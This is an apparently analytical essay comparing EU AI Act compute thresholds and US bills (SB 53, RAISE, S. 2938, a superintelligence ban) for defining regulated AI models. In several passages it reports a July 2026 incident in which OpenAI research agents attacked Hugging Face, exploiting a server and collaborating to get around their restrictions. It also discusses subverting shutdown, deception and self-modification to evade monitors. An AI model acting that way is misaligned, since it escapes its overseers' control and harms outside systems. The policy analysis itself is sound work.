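Testers cannot fully measure a model's capabilities before it exists, so the Act bases a presumption on training compute. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having high-impact capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes this threshold or the provider learns that it will. Some American texts use the same threshold, and others use 10^26 FLOP.

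This standard compares models with each other, whereas Aguirre's tests compare a system with human experts. A model that matched the best in 2024 may therefore fall short in 2026, even if its capabilities haven't changed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the set of models with systemic risk may change with the state of the art and with "potential societal adaptation" to more advanced models. A capability may become less dangerous once people have prepared for it.

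### How the Commission tests for generality

"Significant generality" has no unit of measurement. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission decided it could not precisely list the tasks a general-purpose model must be able to perform, so it uses an indicator instead. A model is probably general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

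The Commission counts language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it thinks no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. It also counts images and video because a model that can generate whatever someone describes is fairly flexible too.

The compute figure comes from one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory passages before the legal text. That recital treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters (adjustable weights) and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission estimated that eight models of roughly this size took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. One with 3.8 billion parameters falls just below 10^23 FLOP, while one with 600 million exceeds it because it was trained on about eleven times as much data.

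Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the draft proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because the smallest models in its original sample came from academic groups and non-profits, which it considered unrepresentative of the developers the Act should cover.

The guidelines give several examples to show when the indicator is wrong:

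| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the indicator? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with broad training on web text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that can do only a few tasks | 10^22 | No | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it can only transcribe |
| Generator of songs with lyrics | 10^24 | Yes | No, if it can only make music |
| Chess or video-game player | 10^24 | No | No |
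| Weather model | 10^24 | No | No |

The Commission also treats a model that sharpens images as meeting the indicator. This is slightly inconsistent, because the indicator mentions only images generated from text, and such a model starts from an image. The model is too narrow to count as general-purpose either way.

In each example, whether the model is general-purpose depends on the range of tasks it can perform, and the compute figure mainly identifies developers who ought to check. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can also be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The compute figure is therefore a sensible filter, but it does not settle hard cases, such as whether a model that translates contracts, summarises them and answers questions about them performs three distinct tasks or one.

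Direct tests could help with such cases. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework by Burden and colleagues that assesses generality from four groups of abilities: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. The Commission has left open the possibility of using benchmarks later, but wants a test that small companies can apply easily.

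### Estimating training compute

For many language models, the guidelines accept a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Producing a prediction for each token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

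A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below the line for systemic risk. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens needs

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is almost four times the threshold. The two models learn from nearly the same amount of text, so the difference is almost entirely due to size. But the smaller model would also cross the line if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens.

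The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them for each token. Suppose a model uses 40 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and is trained on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP if we enter the total number of parameters, which is above the threshold, but 3.6 × 10^24 if we enter only the number used per token, which is below it. The lower figure is closer to the actual computation.

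Alternatively, a company can work from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of chips, L is the training time in seconds, H is each chip's maximum speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that speed in use. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40% of that speed, they reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating compute that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold. A notification must nevertheless state the compute to two significant figures, which is more precision than a 30% margin can support.

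### What counts towards the total

To compare a model with the 10^25 threshold, the provider must add up the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training (the long first stage of training), later fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training examples that another model writes). If the provider generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. The computation that produced an existing model's weights also counts if the provider starts from those weights.

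Compute used for safety tests and failed experiments doesn't count toward the threshold, which is sensible, because counting it would give companies a reason to test less. Compute used to train the "parent" model behind a smaller student model doesn't count either, which leaves open the loophole that Aguirre's proposal would close.

Suppose a company uses the 405-billion-parameter model above to write a trillion tokens of training text. Generating the text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The company then trains a 30-billion-parameter student model on ten trillion tokens, including the synthetic ones, which takes another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The student's official total is about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the threshold. If the larger model's own training also counted, the total would be about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold.

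The Commission's exclusion has a practical advantage, because a company that buys outputs from another firm's model may not know how much computation went into that parent model. But the companies with the best parent models know their own figures, so the Commission could at least require them to count that computation.

### Where scope of action appears

Under Article 51, the European Commission can still designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk. The model must match the most advanced ones either in what it can do or in how much it affects the world (the Article adds the words "or an impact" after capabilities). The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Its *Recital 111* page lists some of these criteria: the quality or size of the training data, the number of business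 and end users, the types of input and output, the level of autonomy and scalability, and the tools the model can access.

This is the closest the rules for models come to Bengio's scope of action. The European Commission writes in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when it designates a model. It also explains that the Act has no separate category for AI agents because its definitions of models and systems already cover them.

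A modest model with access to thousands of companies' bank accounts might have a large impact without outstanding capabilities. The phrase "or an impact" seems to allow the Commission to designate such a model, but the definition of systemic risk refers to risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider could argue that a less capable model cannot present such a risk, however widely people use it. The recital supports designation, because it treats a significant impact through reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

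Affordances also appear in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary set of measures that providers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. Bengio, who set out the four conditions, helped to write the Code as chair of one of its working groups.

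According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter requires every such provider to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. When identifying sources of these risks, providers must consider a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, lists evading human oversight as an example of a capability, and lawlessness and poor reliability as examples of propensities. Affordances include the degree of human oversight.

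The Code's list of sources is a better description of risk than a compute figure, but a provider needs it only after the Act has already classified its model:

| Feature of the model | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| Significant generality | Triggers the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data |
| More than 10^25 FLOP in training | Triggers notification and the duties for systemic risk, unless the provider successfully contests the classification |
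| Autonomy, tools and number of users | Inform the Commission's decision to designate a model; duties begin when it tells the provider |
| Propensities and affordances in the Code | Inform the risk assessment of a provider that already has the duties for systemic risk |

The Act's rules for systems regulate scope more directly, through a system's purpose. Certain uses in eight sensitive areas, such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement, count as high-risk. People must be able to oversee high-risk systems in a way that suits the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. An agent that pays a small firm's suppliers doesn't obviously fit any of the eight areas, however much money it controls. These rules will also take effect later. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, had delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027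 and August 2028.

### The case for a compute threshold

The best argument for using compute is that developers can estimate it before training. The Commission expects a company to do so before a large training run begins, and to notify it immediately if the estimate is over 10^25 floating-point operations. Regulators can then ask about safety plans while the developer can still change them. A test of the finished model would be more informative, but by then the developer would have paid for the training and would be eager to release the model.

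Compute is also easy to calculate. A rough estimate needs only two numbers, whereas a serious evaluation of cyber or biological capabilities requires specialists and may produce a disputed result. A small company with a 70-billion-parameter model can work out in minutes that it is probably below the threshold. The Commission has to apply the same rule to companies across the world, so this simplicity is worth some inaccuracy.

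A large training run is also relatively hard to hide. Running 10,000 chips for a month leaves invoices, electricity bills and employees who know about it. However, the provider calculates its own compute total, and the exclusions give it some room to understate the figure. The Commission would need to request records to check a suspicious figure.

None of this shows that compute measures danger well, and the Commission itself calls it an imperfect proxy. The argument is that regulators can use a poor measure early on to decide where to apply better ones later.

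### More efficient training

Suppose better methods halve the computation needed for a given capability every year. A capability that required 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would require 10^25 in 2026 and 5 × 10^24 in 2027, so new models with that capability would drop below the threshold.

More companies can now afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. If the leading developers use a hundred times as much, a company that barely crosses the threshold may be far behind the frontier, yet it has the same duties. The chairs and vice-chairs of the Code's safety working groups raised this concern in a statement that artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. They write that they drafted the safety chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would need it. They thought the threshold may have been appropriate when the Act passed but could soon stop being so.

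One of the Act's two remedies lets the provider of a model above the compute threshold argue, using benchmark results or forecasts, that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The provider of the 405-billion-parameter model might well succeed with this argument today. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. Safeguards don't help the argument, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage a systemic risk rather than evidence that the model has none.

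The Commission can also change the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require a new AI Act. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission should raise the threshold as training runs grow if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, but lower it as training becomes more efficient if the aim is to cover every model above a certain level of danger.

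The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is a reason to raise the compute threshold. That would be reasonable if society's defences improved as quickly as capabilities spread, but many organisations are still slow to install patches. A better solution would be to keep a fairly low threshold for notification and use tests of specific dangers to decide which providers must meet the full duties. The Commission could partly achieve this through its power to add benchmarks and indicators, although the Act currently ties both notification and the full duties to the same threshold.

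### Training after the first stage

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers or actions, has become a major source of improvement after pre-training. The Act requires the provider to include the compute it uses in the model's cumulative total and to monitor that total throughout the model's life, although critics of compute thresholds sometimes write as if this compute were not counted. If the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model spent a further 4 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.03 × 10^25 and the company would have to notify the Commission.

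The main problem with a single compute total is that it counts all operations equally, although an operation used for reinforcement learning may improve a model more, or in more dangerous ways, than one used for pre-training. OpenAI's research model learned to collaborate and persist through this kind of reinforcement learning, and those tendencies mattered a great deal in the July attack.

When another company modifies the model, the guidelines treat that company as a new provider only if the change is significant. The indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a third is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. For the larger one, it is about 1.3 × 10^25, so another company could use more than 10^25 FLOP to retrain it and still be below the indicator. If that company had used the same amount of compute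 to train a model from scratch, it would have had to notify the Commission.

The Commission uses a fraction because the same additional data takes more computation to process in a larger model. This is fair to companies that modify small models but too generous to those that modify large ones. Safety depends on how the modification changes the model, and training on a few well-chosen examples may be enough to weaken its safeguards. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion and expects to revisit it.

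### Computation and tools after release

The Act's training compute total includes only computation intended to improve the model before deployment, so a model's total is the same whether it reasons for an hour or answers in a second.

The legal test can handle this. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, and the compute figure only creates a presumption that it does. A smaller model that reaches the frontier through long reasoning therefore qualifies. But the Commission does not expect providers of models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to notify it unless it has designated their model, so someone at the Commission or on the scientific panel has to notice the model and act.

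Tools create a harder problem, because the company that adds them often isn't the model's provider. A developer might sell a text-only model to a thousand firms, some of which connect it to email, payment systems or factory equipment. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found that the boundary between a model and a system is often unclear. They propose counting only the architecture and trained parameters as the model, so a bank account connected to it would be part of the system.

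In a Chinese case about who was responsible for a system's behaviour, the court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material, because components of their application had elicited that material from the underlying model. The same reasoning would make a firm that connects a model to its bank account responsible for that connection. This seems right, but it doesn't require the model's developer to prepare for what the firm might do.

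The Act addresses dangerous tool use through designation, which works best for tools that the provider supplies or expects. A provider that contests its classification should ideally describe the tool use it expects, so the Commission can assess more than the model alone. But an agent can gain access to a new system much faster than designation can take effect. If a popular tool appears after release, someone must recognise the danger before the model is designated, and the provider's duties begin only after the Commission has informed it.

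### Enforcement from August 2026

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can request information, evaluate models, require safeguards, recall a model from the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The compute threshold had not changed when enforcement began. Article 51, as consolidated on 27 July 2026 with the Digital Omnibus amendments, still sets the presumption at 10^25 FLOP.

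Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission treats everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. A product released in 2026 with a new name and much better abilities could therefore avoid enforcement until then if it comes from the same pre-training run as one of those older models. The Commission adopted this rule because it is hard to say when an update becomes a new model. But the rule gives the longest delay to companies that improve an old model through later training, the source of much recent progress.

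OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, a few weeks before the enforcement powers began, illustrates how the rules would apply to a similar case now. The Commission considers that the duty to report serious incidents covers cyberattacks and other serious security breaches related to a model or its infrastructure. According to BCLP, the deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

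It is less clear whether the duty covered the main model in the attack. OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the agents, and the Act excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. If that model came from the same pre-training run as a product on the EU market, the two would count as one model under the guidelines, and the duties would apply. If it had its own pre-training run, the duties probably would not apply, although some internal uses count as placing a model on the market, such as those essential to a service for customers.

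The rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already used, so OpenAI might have had to report the incident anyway. A company that ran the same test with only an unreleased model from a separate pre-training run might not have to report such an incident, even if its agents were just as capable and reached just as many outside systems.

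## United States laws and bills on frontier models and superintelligence

American lawmakers have used three definitions of the AI systems they want to govern. California and New York define them by the size of the model, as the EU does. A 2025 Senate bill defines superintelligence by combining cognitive performance with autonomy. A 2026 bill would ban any system that exceeds human cognitive performance or could disempower humanity. The definition determines which models the law covers and affects what a regulator would have to prove, which ranges from a figure in a company's records to whether a system could disempower humanity.

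### Definitions based on size

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about their training, security and safety test results. This threshold was ten times the EU's. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

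California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Counting integer operations (arithmetic on whole numbers) stops a developer from getting below the threshold by changing the number format its chips use. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same compute threshold and, since its 2026 amendments, the same revenue threshold.

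In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan put forward a discussion draft of national rules, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later training, used more than 10^26 operations. Its developer has duties as a "frontier developer" only if the company and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue the year before, and is a large frontier developer if they had more than $500 million.

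| Text | Compute threshold | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | None for basic duties; $500 million for the full duties |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | $500 million |
| Great American AI Act draft | 10^26 | $50 million, with a higher tier at $500 million |

The revenue tests spare universities and small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of whether a young company can build a dangerous model. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. A start-up with $3 billion from investors and almost no customers could easily afford this. Under SB 53, it would have only the basic duties. Under the House draft, it would not be a frontier developer at all, even if its model were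 the most capable in the world.

Counting spending on compute as well as revenue would easily fix this. A university that rents a few hundred chips would still be exempt.

### Scope of action in the definition of catastrophic risk

None of these definitions of a covered model mentions tools, permissions or the number of users. In SB 53, scope of action appears in the definition of catastrophic risk instead. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of these ways:

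- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Help with a weapon depends mainly on the model's knowledge, since a person does the rest. An unsupervised cyberattack also depends on which systems the model can access and how many of its actions someone checks. The House draft has nearly the same list.

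Scope of action appears only in SB 53's definition of risk, so it affects what a developer has to plan for but not which developers have to plan. A company that trained a modest model with 10^24 operations and connected it to the computers of 5,000 hospitals would have no duties under the law, even though the model could cause the kind of harm the law describes. The developer of a frontier chatbot that only writes text does have duties, including considering how its model might evade control.

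The House draft partly closes this gap. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples include adding a new feature and releasing the model's weights. A developer that gave its chatbot access to bank accounts could therefore need a new assessment, even without retraining the model. But the definition applies only to models already above the compute threshold, so it wouldn't help with the hospitals. It is also unclear whether the definition covers tools that a customer adds.

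SB 53's reference to "a single incident" creates another difficulty. If 100,000 copies of an agent each wrongly took $15,000, the total would be $1.5 billion, but a developer could argue that these were 100,000 small incidents. The draft does not refer to "a single incident", so the losses would be easier to count together. That seems better suited to agents, because many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once.

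### Cognitive performance combined with autonomy

On 29 September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, known as S. 2938. It defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has, or that someone could easily modify to have, all of these characteristics:

- **Autonomy:** it can operate "autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time in open-ended environments" while pursuing broad objectives.
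- **Cognitive performance:** it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks", including decision-making and learning.
- **Self-modification:** it could potentially change or improve its own functions "in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight", with substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity.

The autonomy and performance requirements in S. 2938 resemble Aguirre's definition of AGI, which combines autonomy, generality and intelligence. The bill also requires that a system be able to modify itself in a way that threatens oversight. A system that equalled people at most tasks and worked alone for months would fall outside the bill's definition without that ability.

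The bill's main duties apply to the developer of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not the system meets this definition. The developer would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, model weights and training details. It could not release the system until it complied, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

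The definition of superintelligence affects what the programme would study. The programme would help Congress determine whether controlled AI systems could reach superintelligence, and develop options for preventing or managing that, "including potential nationalization". A fairly vague definition is tolerable for this purpose because a company could not be fined for building a system that meets it.

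S. 2938 would also collect data on the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss-of-control scenarios. Such a scenario occurs when an AI system does any of the following:

- "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming"
- breaks rules set by its designers or operators
- changes its operating rules or safety constraints without authorisation
- "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators"
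- pursues goals its designers or operators did not intend
- "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms"
- otherwise behaves unpredictably in a way that harms humanity

Only the last item requires harm. A chatbot that answers in English after its operator told it to use French has behaved contrary to its instructions, so on a literal reading this is a loss-of-control scenario. The July attack on Hugging Face would be one too. If the programme reported that a model had a 30% chance of such a scenario, Congress would not know whether to expect a minor error or a cyberattack. Grading scenarios by severity and persistence, as Stix and colleagues do (see the background section), would make the figure much more useful.

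The item on intended scope is still a valuable addition because it gives investigators a reason to compare what a developer meant a system to reach with what it did reach. That comparison best explains the 2026 incidents. But the item works only if the developer wrote down the intended scope beforehand. A company that describes its agent's purpose as "assist with business tasks" could say that almost anything was within scope.

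S. 2938 might also have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model, if it was large enough. The bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so its ban on deployment would not apply to internal tests. However, the duty to take part in the programme covers anyone who starts to train a large system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". OpenAI could argue that a research model is not for use in commerce, but that argument might fail because the company's tests supported a commercial business.

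### Exceeding people, or matching them

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the bill itself on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules. Their descriptions of superintelligence changed in between:

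| Description | Comparison with people | Range of abilities | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, 3 September | Match or exceed | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | Could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including by "overthrowing or undermining" the US government |
| Press release, 3 September | Surpass | Not stated | Could overthrow human governments, or has dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands |
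| Press release, 23 September | Exceed | "Most domains" | Could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The "match or exceed" wording comes from Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sen. Sanders's office published the same day, used "surpass", so the sponsors may not have thought much about the difference at first. The Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reproduces the release of 23 September.

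"Exceed" is more likely to reflect the bill as unveiled. The later release accompanied the bill, and the Associated Press, which received the bill before other outlets, also reported that it covers a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability" (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). But press releases often use simplified wording, and a court would apply the wording of the statute.

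Whether the ban covers AGI as well as superintelligence could depend on the word "match". The legislation tracker BillTrack50 describes a 2025 defence bill that defines AGI as AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks. The definition in the summary of 3 September would cover more systems, since "a broad range" of tasks could be fewer than most. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced his bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could qualify as AGI. If he was right, a ban using the summary's definition would have covered a product already on sale.

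The two changes in wording also matter in more ordinary cases. Suppose a regulator tests a system in ten domains and finds that it is clearly better than people in four, about equal in three and worse in three. The first definition bans the system because it matches or exceeds people in seven domains, which is surely a broad range. The later definition does not, because the system exceeds people in only four, which is not most.

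The summary also covered systems that someone "can easily" modify to reach the human level. S. 2938 also uses that phrase, but the later release omits it. Without it, a developer could try to avoid the ban by withholding a memory tool or a few days of training, then letting customers add what was missing.

### Banning the precursors

The bill would also ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The 23 September release also lists AI that develops new AI in place of people. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar considered it critical that the bill targets such recursive self-improvement.

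This part could affect current products more than the ban on superintelligence itself would. Any model that can write a convincing detective story has the capacity to deceive, and a coding agent can often edit the scaffolding that controls it. If "capacity" has its ordinary meaning, this part would cover most capable chatbots. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI systems, so the sponsors presumably intend something narrower.

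A ban on deception would work better if it were based on propensity rather than capability. A regulator could measure how often a system deceives its users without being asked to, and set a maximum rate. This would allow a chatbot to write fiction but not to lie about whether it has finished a task. For weapons, capability is the right basis, because a malicious user will ask for help.

The new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from existing systems, but it could not alter copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

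### Three systems under each definition

Three examples illustrate how the laws and bills differ. The first is a frontier chatbot with no tools, trained with 3 × 10^26 operations by a company with several billion dollars in revenue. (The compute figure is invented because leading developers rarely publish theirs.) The second is the same model running as an agent, with internet access, a bank account and administrator rights on a company's computers. The third is a biology model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations, almost entirely on genetic sequences. It designs proteins and viruses better than any human expert but can do nothing else.

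| Definition | Chatbot | Agent | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53, RAISE Act and House draft | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| S. 2938, testing duties | Covered | Covered | Missed |
| S. 2938, superintelligence | Uncertain | Uncertain | Missed |
| Ban, "match or exceed" across "a broad range" | Probably covered | Probably covered | Missed, unless it could disempower humanity |
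| Ban, "exceed" across "most domains" | Uncertain | Uncertain | Missed, unless it could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Ban on precursors | Covered if the capacity to deceive is enough | Covered if the capacity to deceive or modify itself is enough | Covered if it helps to design weapons |

The compute thresholds apply equally to the chatbot and the agent because both run on the same model. One advantage is that the developer has to prepare before any customer connects the model to something important. But the rules give a regulator no reason to scrutinize the agent more closely, even though it could do far more immediate damage.

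The superintelligence definition in S. 2938 also groups chatbots with agents, but for a better reason. It includes systems that someone could easily modify, and a chatbot is easy to turn into an agent. The uncertainty is mostly about self-modification. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions in July by exploiting a server and working together, but that changed their surroundings, not their own functions. A model that could retrain itself to hide its behaviour from monitors would be a much clearer case of self-modification.

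The disempowerment test in the ban is the only one that might separate the chatbot from the agent. The summary of 3 September refers to capabilities to "plan and execute" the disempowerment of humanity. A chatbot might be able to devise a plan but not carry it out, while an agent with enough connections might be able to do both. This test comes closer than any other American definition to Bengio's scope of action. However, a prosecutor might argue that a chatbot could execute the plan by persuading its users to act, which Bengio would also count as scope of action.

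The most troubling omission is the biology model, which could help a trained scientist design a dangerous virus. SB 53 would not require its developer to assess that risk, because the model's compute is fifty times below the threshold and its training data is too narrow for it to count as a foundation model. The revoked order would have covered it through the special threshold for biological data. Adding that threshold to the state laws would be a simple improvement, but many harmless models of genes and proteins would also exceed it, so it should trigger a quick screening rather than the full set of duties.

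### What a regulator would have to prove

Compute and revenue are easy to prove from a company's records, and two competent investigators should get roughly the same answer.

Cognitive performance is much harder to measure because the result depends on how the regulator divides up human abilities. Suppose a system exceeds people in most domains, six out of ten, including mathematics and general knowledge, and falls short in the other four. If the developer persuades a court to split each of the four weak domains into two, the system now exceeds people in only six of fourteen, or 43%, although it has not changed. Legislators would also need to specify which people the system is compared with, as Morris and colleagues do in their levels.

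Autonomy is easier to measure directly, but a court would still need a better test and a specific duration, because METR's time horizons are unreliable above 16 hours and S. 2938 refers to "long stretches of time" without giving a number.

No test can show directly that a system could disempower humanity. Regulators would have to combine evidence about its abilities in hacking, persuasion and weapons design with an argument about what it could achieve by using them together. Experts, including some hired by the defendant, would disagree about that argument.

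The choice between "all" and "either" also matters. S. 2938 requires three characteristics, while the ban requires only one of two. Suppose a regulator has an 80% chance of proving each characteristic that a dangerous system really has, and a 5% chance of wrongly finding each one in a harmless system. If the findings are independent, the results are:

| Rule | Chance of catching a dangerous system that has every characteristic | Chance of wrongly catching a harmless system |
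|---|---|---|
| All three characteristics | 0.8^3 = 51% | 0.05^3 = 0.0125% |
| Either of two characteristics | 1 − 0.2^2 = 96% | 1 − 0.95^2 = 9.75% |

The findings would not really be independent, because a tester who overestimates a model in one respect may overestimate it in others. The numbers still illustrate the reasonable principle that catching some harmless systems is acceptable for a rule that triggers an inspection but not for one that sends people to prison.

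Under the ban, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which its sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that dissolves a company and permanently stops it from doing business. American prosecutors must prove a criminal case beyond reasonable doubt, and courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it prohibits. An engineer who starts a training run can't know whether the finished model will exceed people in 49% or 51% of domains. The bill would be much easier to enforce if it made it a crime to train a model above a stated size without the department's approval.

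The pause also needs a clear boundary, but the sponsors' summaries refer only to "advanced AI". A threshold of 10^25 training operations would stop developers from training models like the 405-billion-parameter one in the last section, which took 3.8 × 10^25. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would allow such models, and the pause would then affect mainly the largest companies.

### The case for and against the two federal bills

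Supporters of S. 2938 emphasise that the government would learn what companies are building. In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to stop the race to superintelligence, praises the requirement to disclose essentially everything about a system before deployment. This would show officials how the technology is developing and help them decide what to do next. MIRI also likes the bill's focus on loss of control, scheming and weapons, which it considers the most important ways for AI to fail.

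Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) criticises the bill as "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly grow into active regulation. The description is only partly right, because the bill gives the Department of Energy no power to stop a developer who cooperates from releasing its system, however badly the tests go. The prediction is nearly right, and the sponsors hardly hide it. The bill would require the department to recommend a permanent system of federal oversight to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements.

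The same commentator points out that the bill provides no new funding, which seems a more serious problem. The department would need to hire specialists away from companies that pay them well. It would also hold copies of some of the most valuable and dangerous model weights, making it an obvious target for foreign spies. A programme that can't afford good security might be worse than none. The department could reduce the risk of theft by testing models on the developers' own computers whenever possible.

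The best argument for the ban is that punishment after the fact is useless if nobody can control the system that caused the harm. Sanders says it is irresponsible to let companies build more advanced products when their leaders acknowledge that they are losing control. Some of the companies' employees agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games."

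Sanders's office also argues that voluntary promises have failed. It cites past commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their technology became too dangerous, and claims that none has taken meaningful steps to honour them. That claim is too strong, since OpenAI had paused some of its training and internal work in August. But OpenAI itself decided when to start again, so the pause supports Casar's point that other industries don't get to set rules according to their own tolerance for risk.

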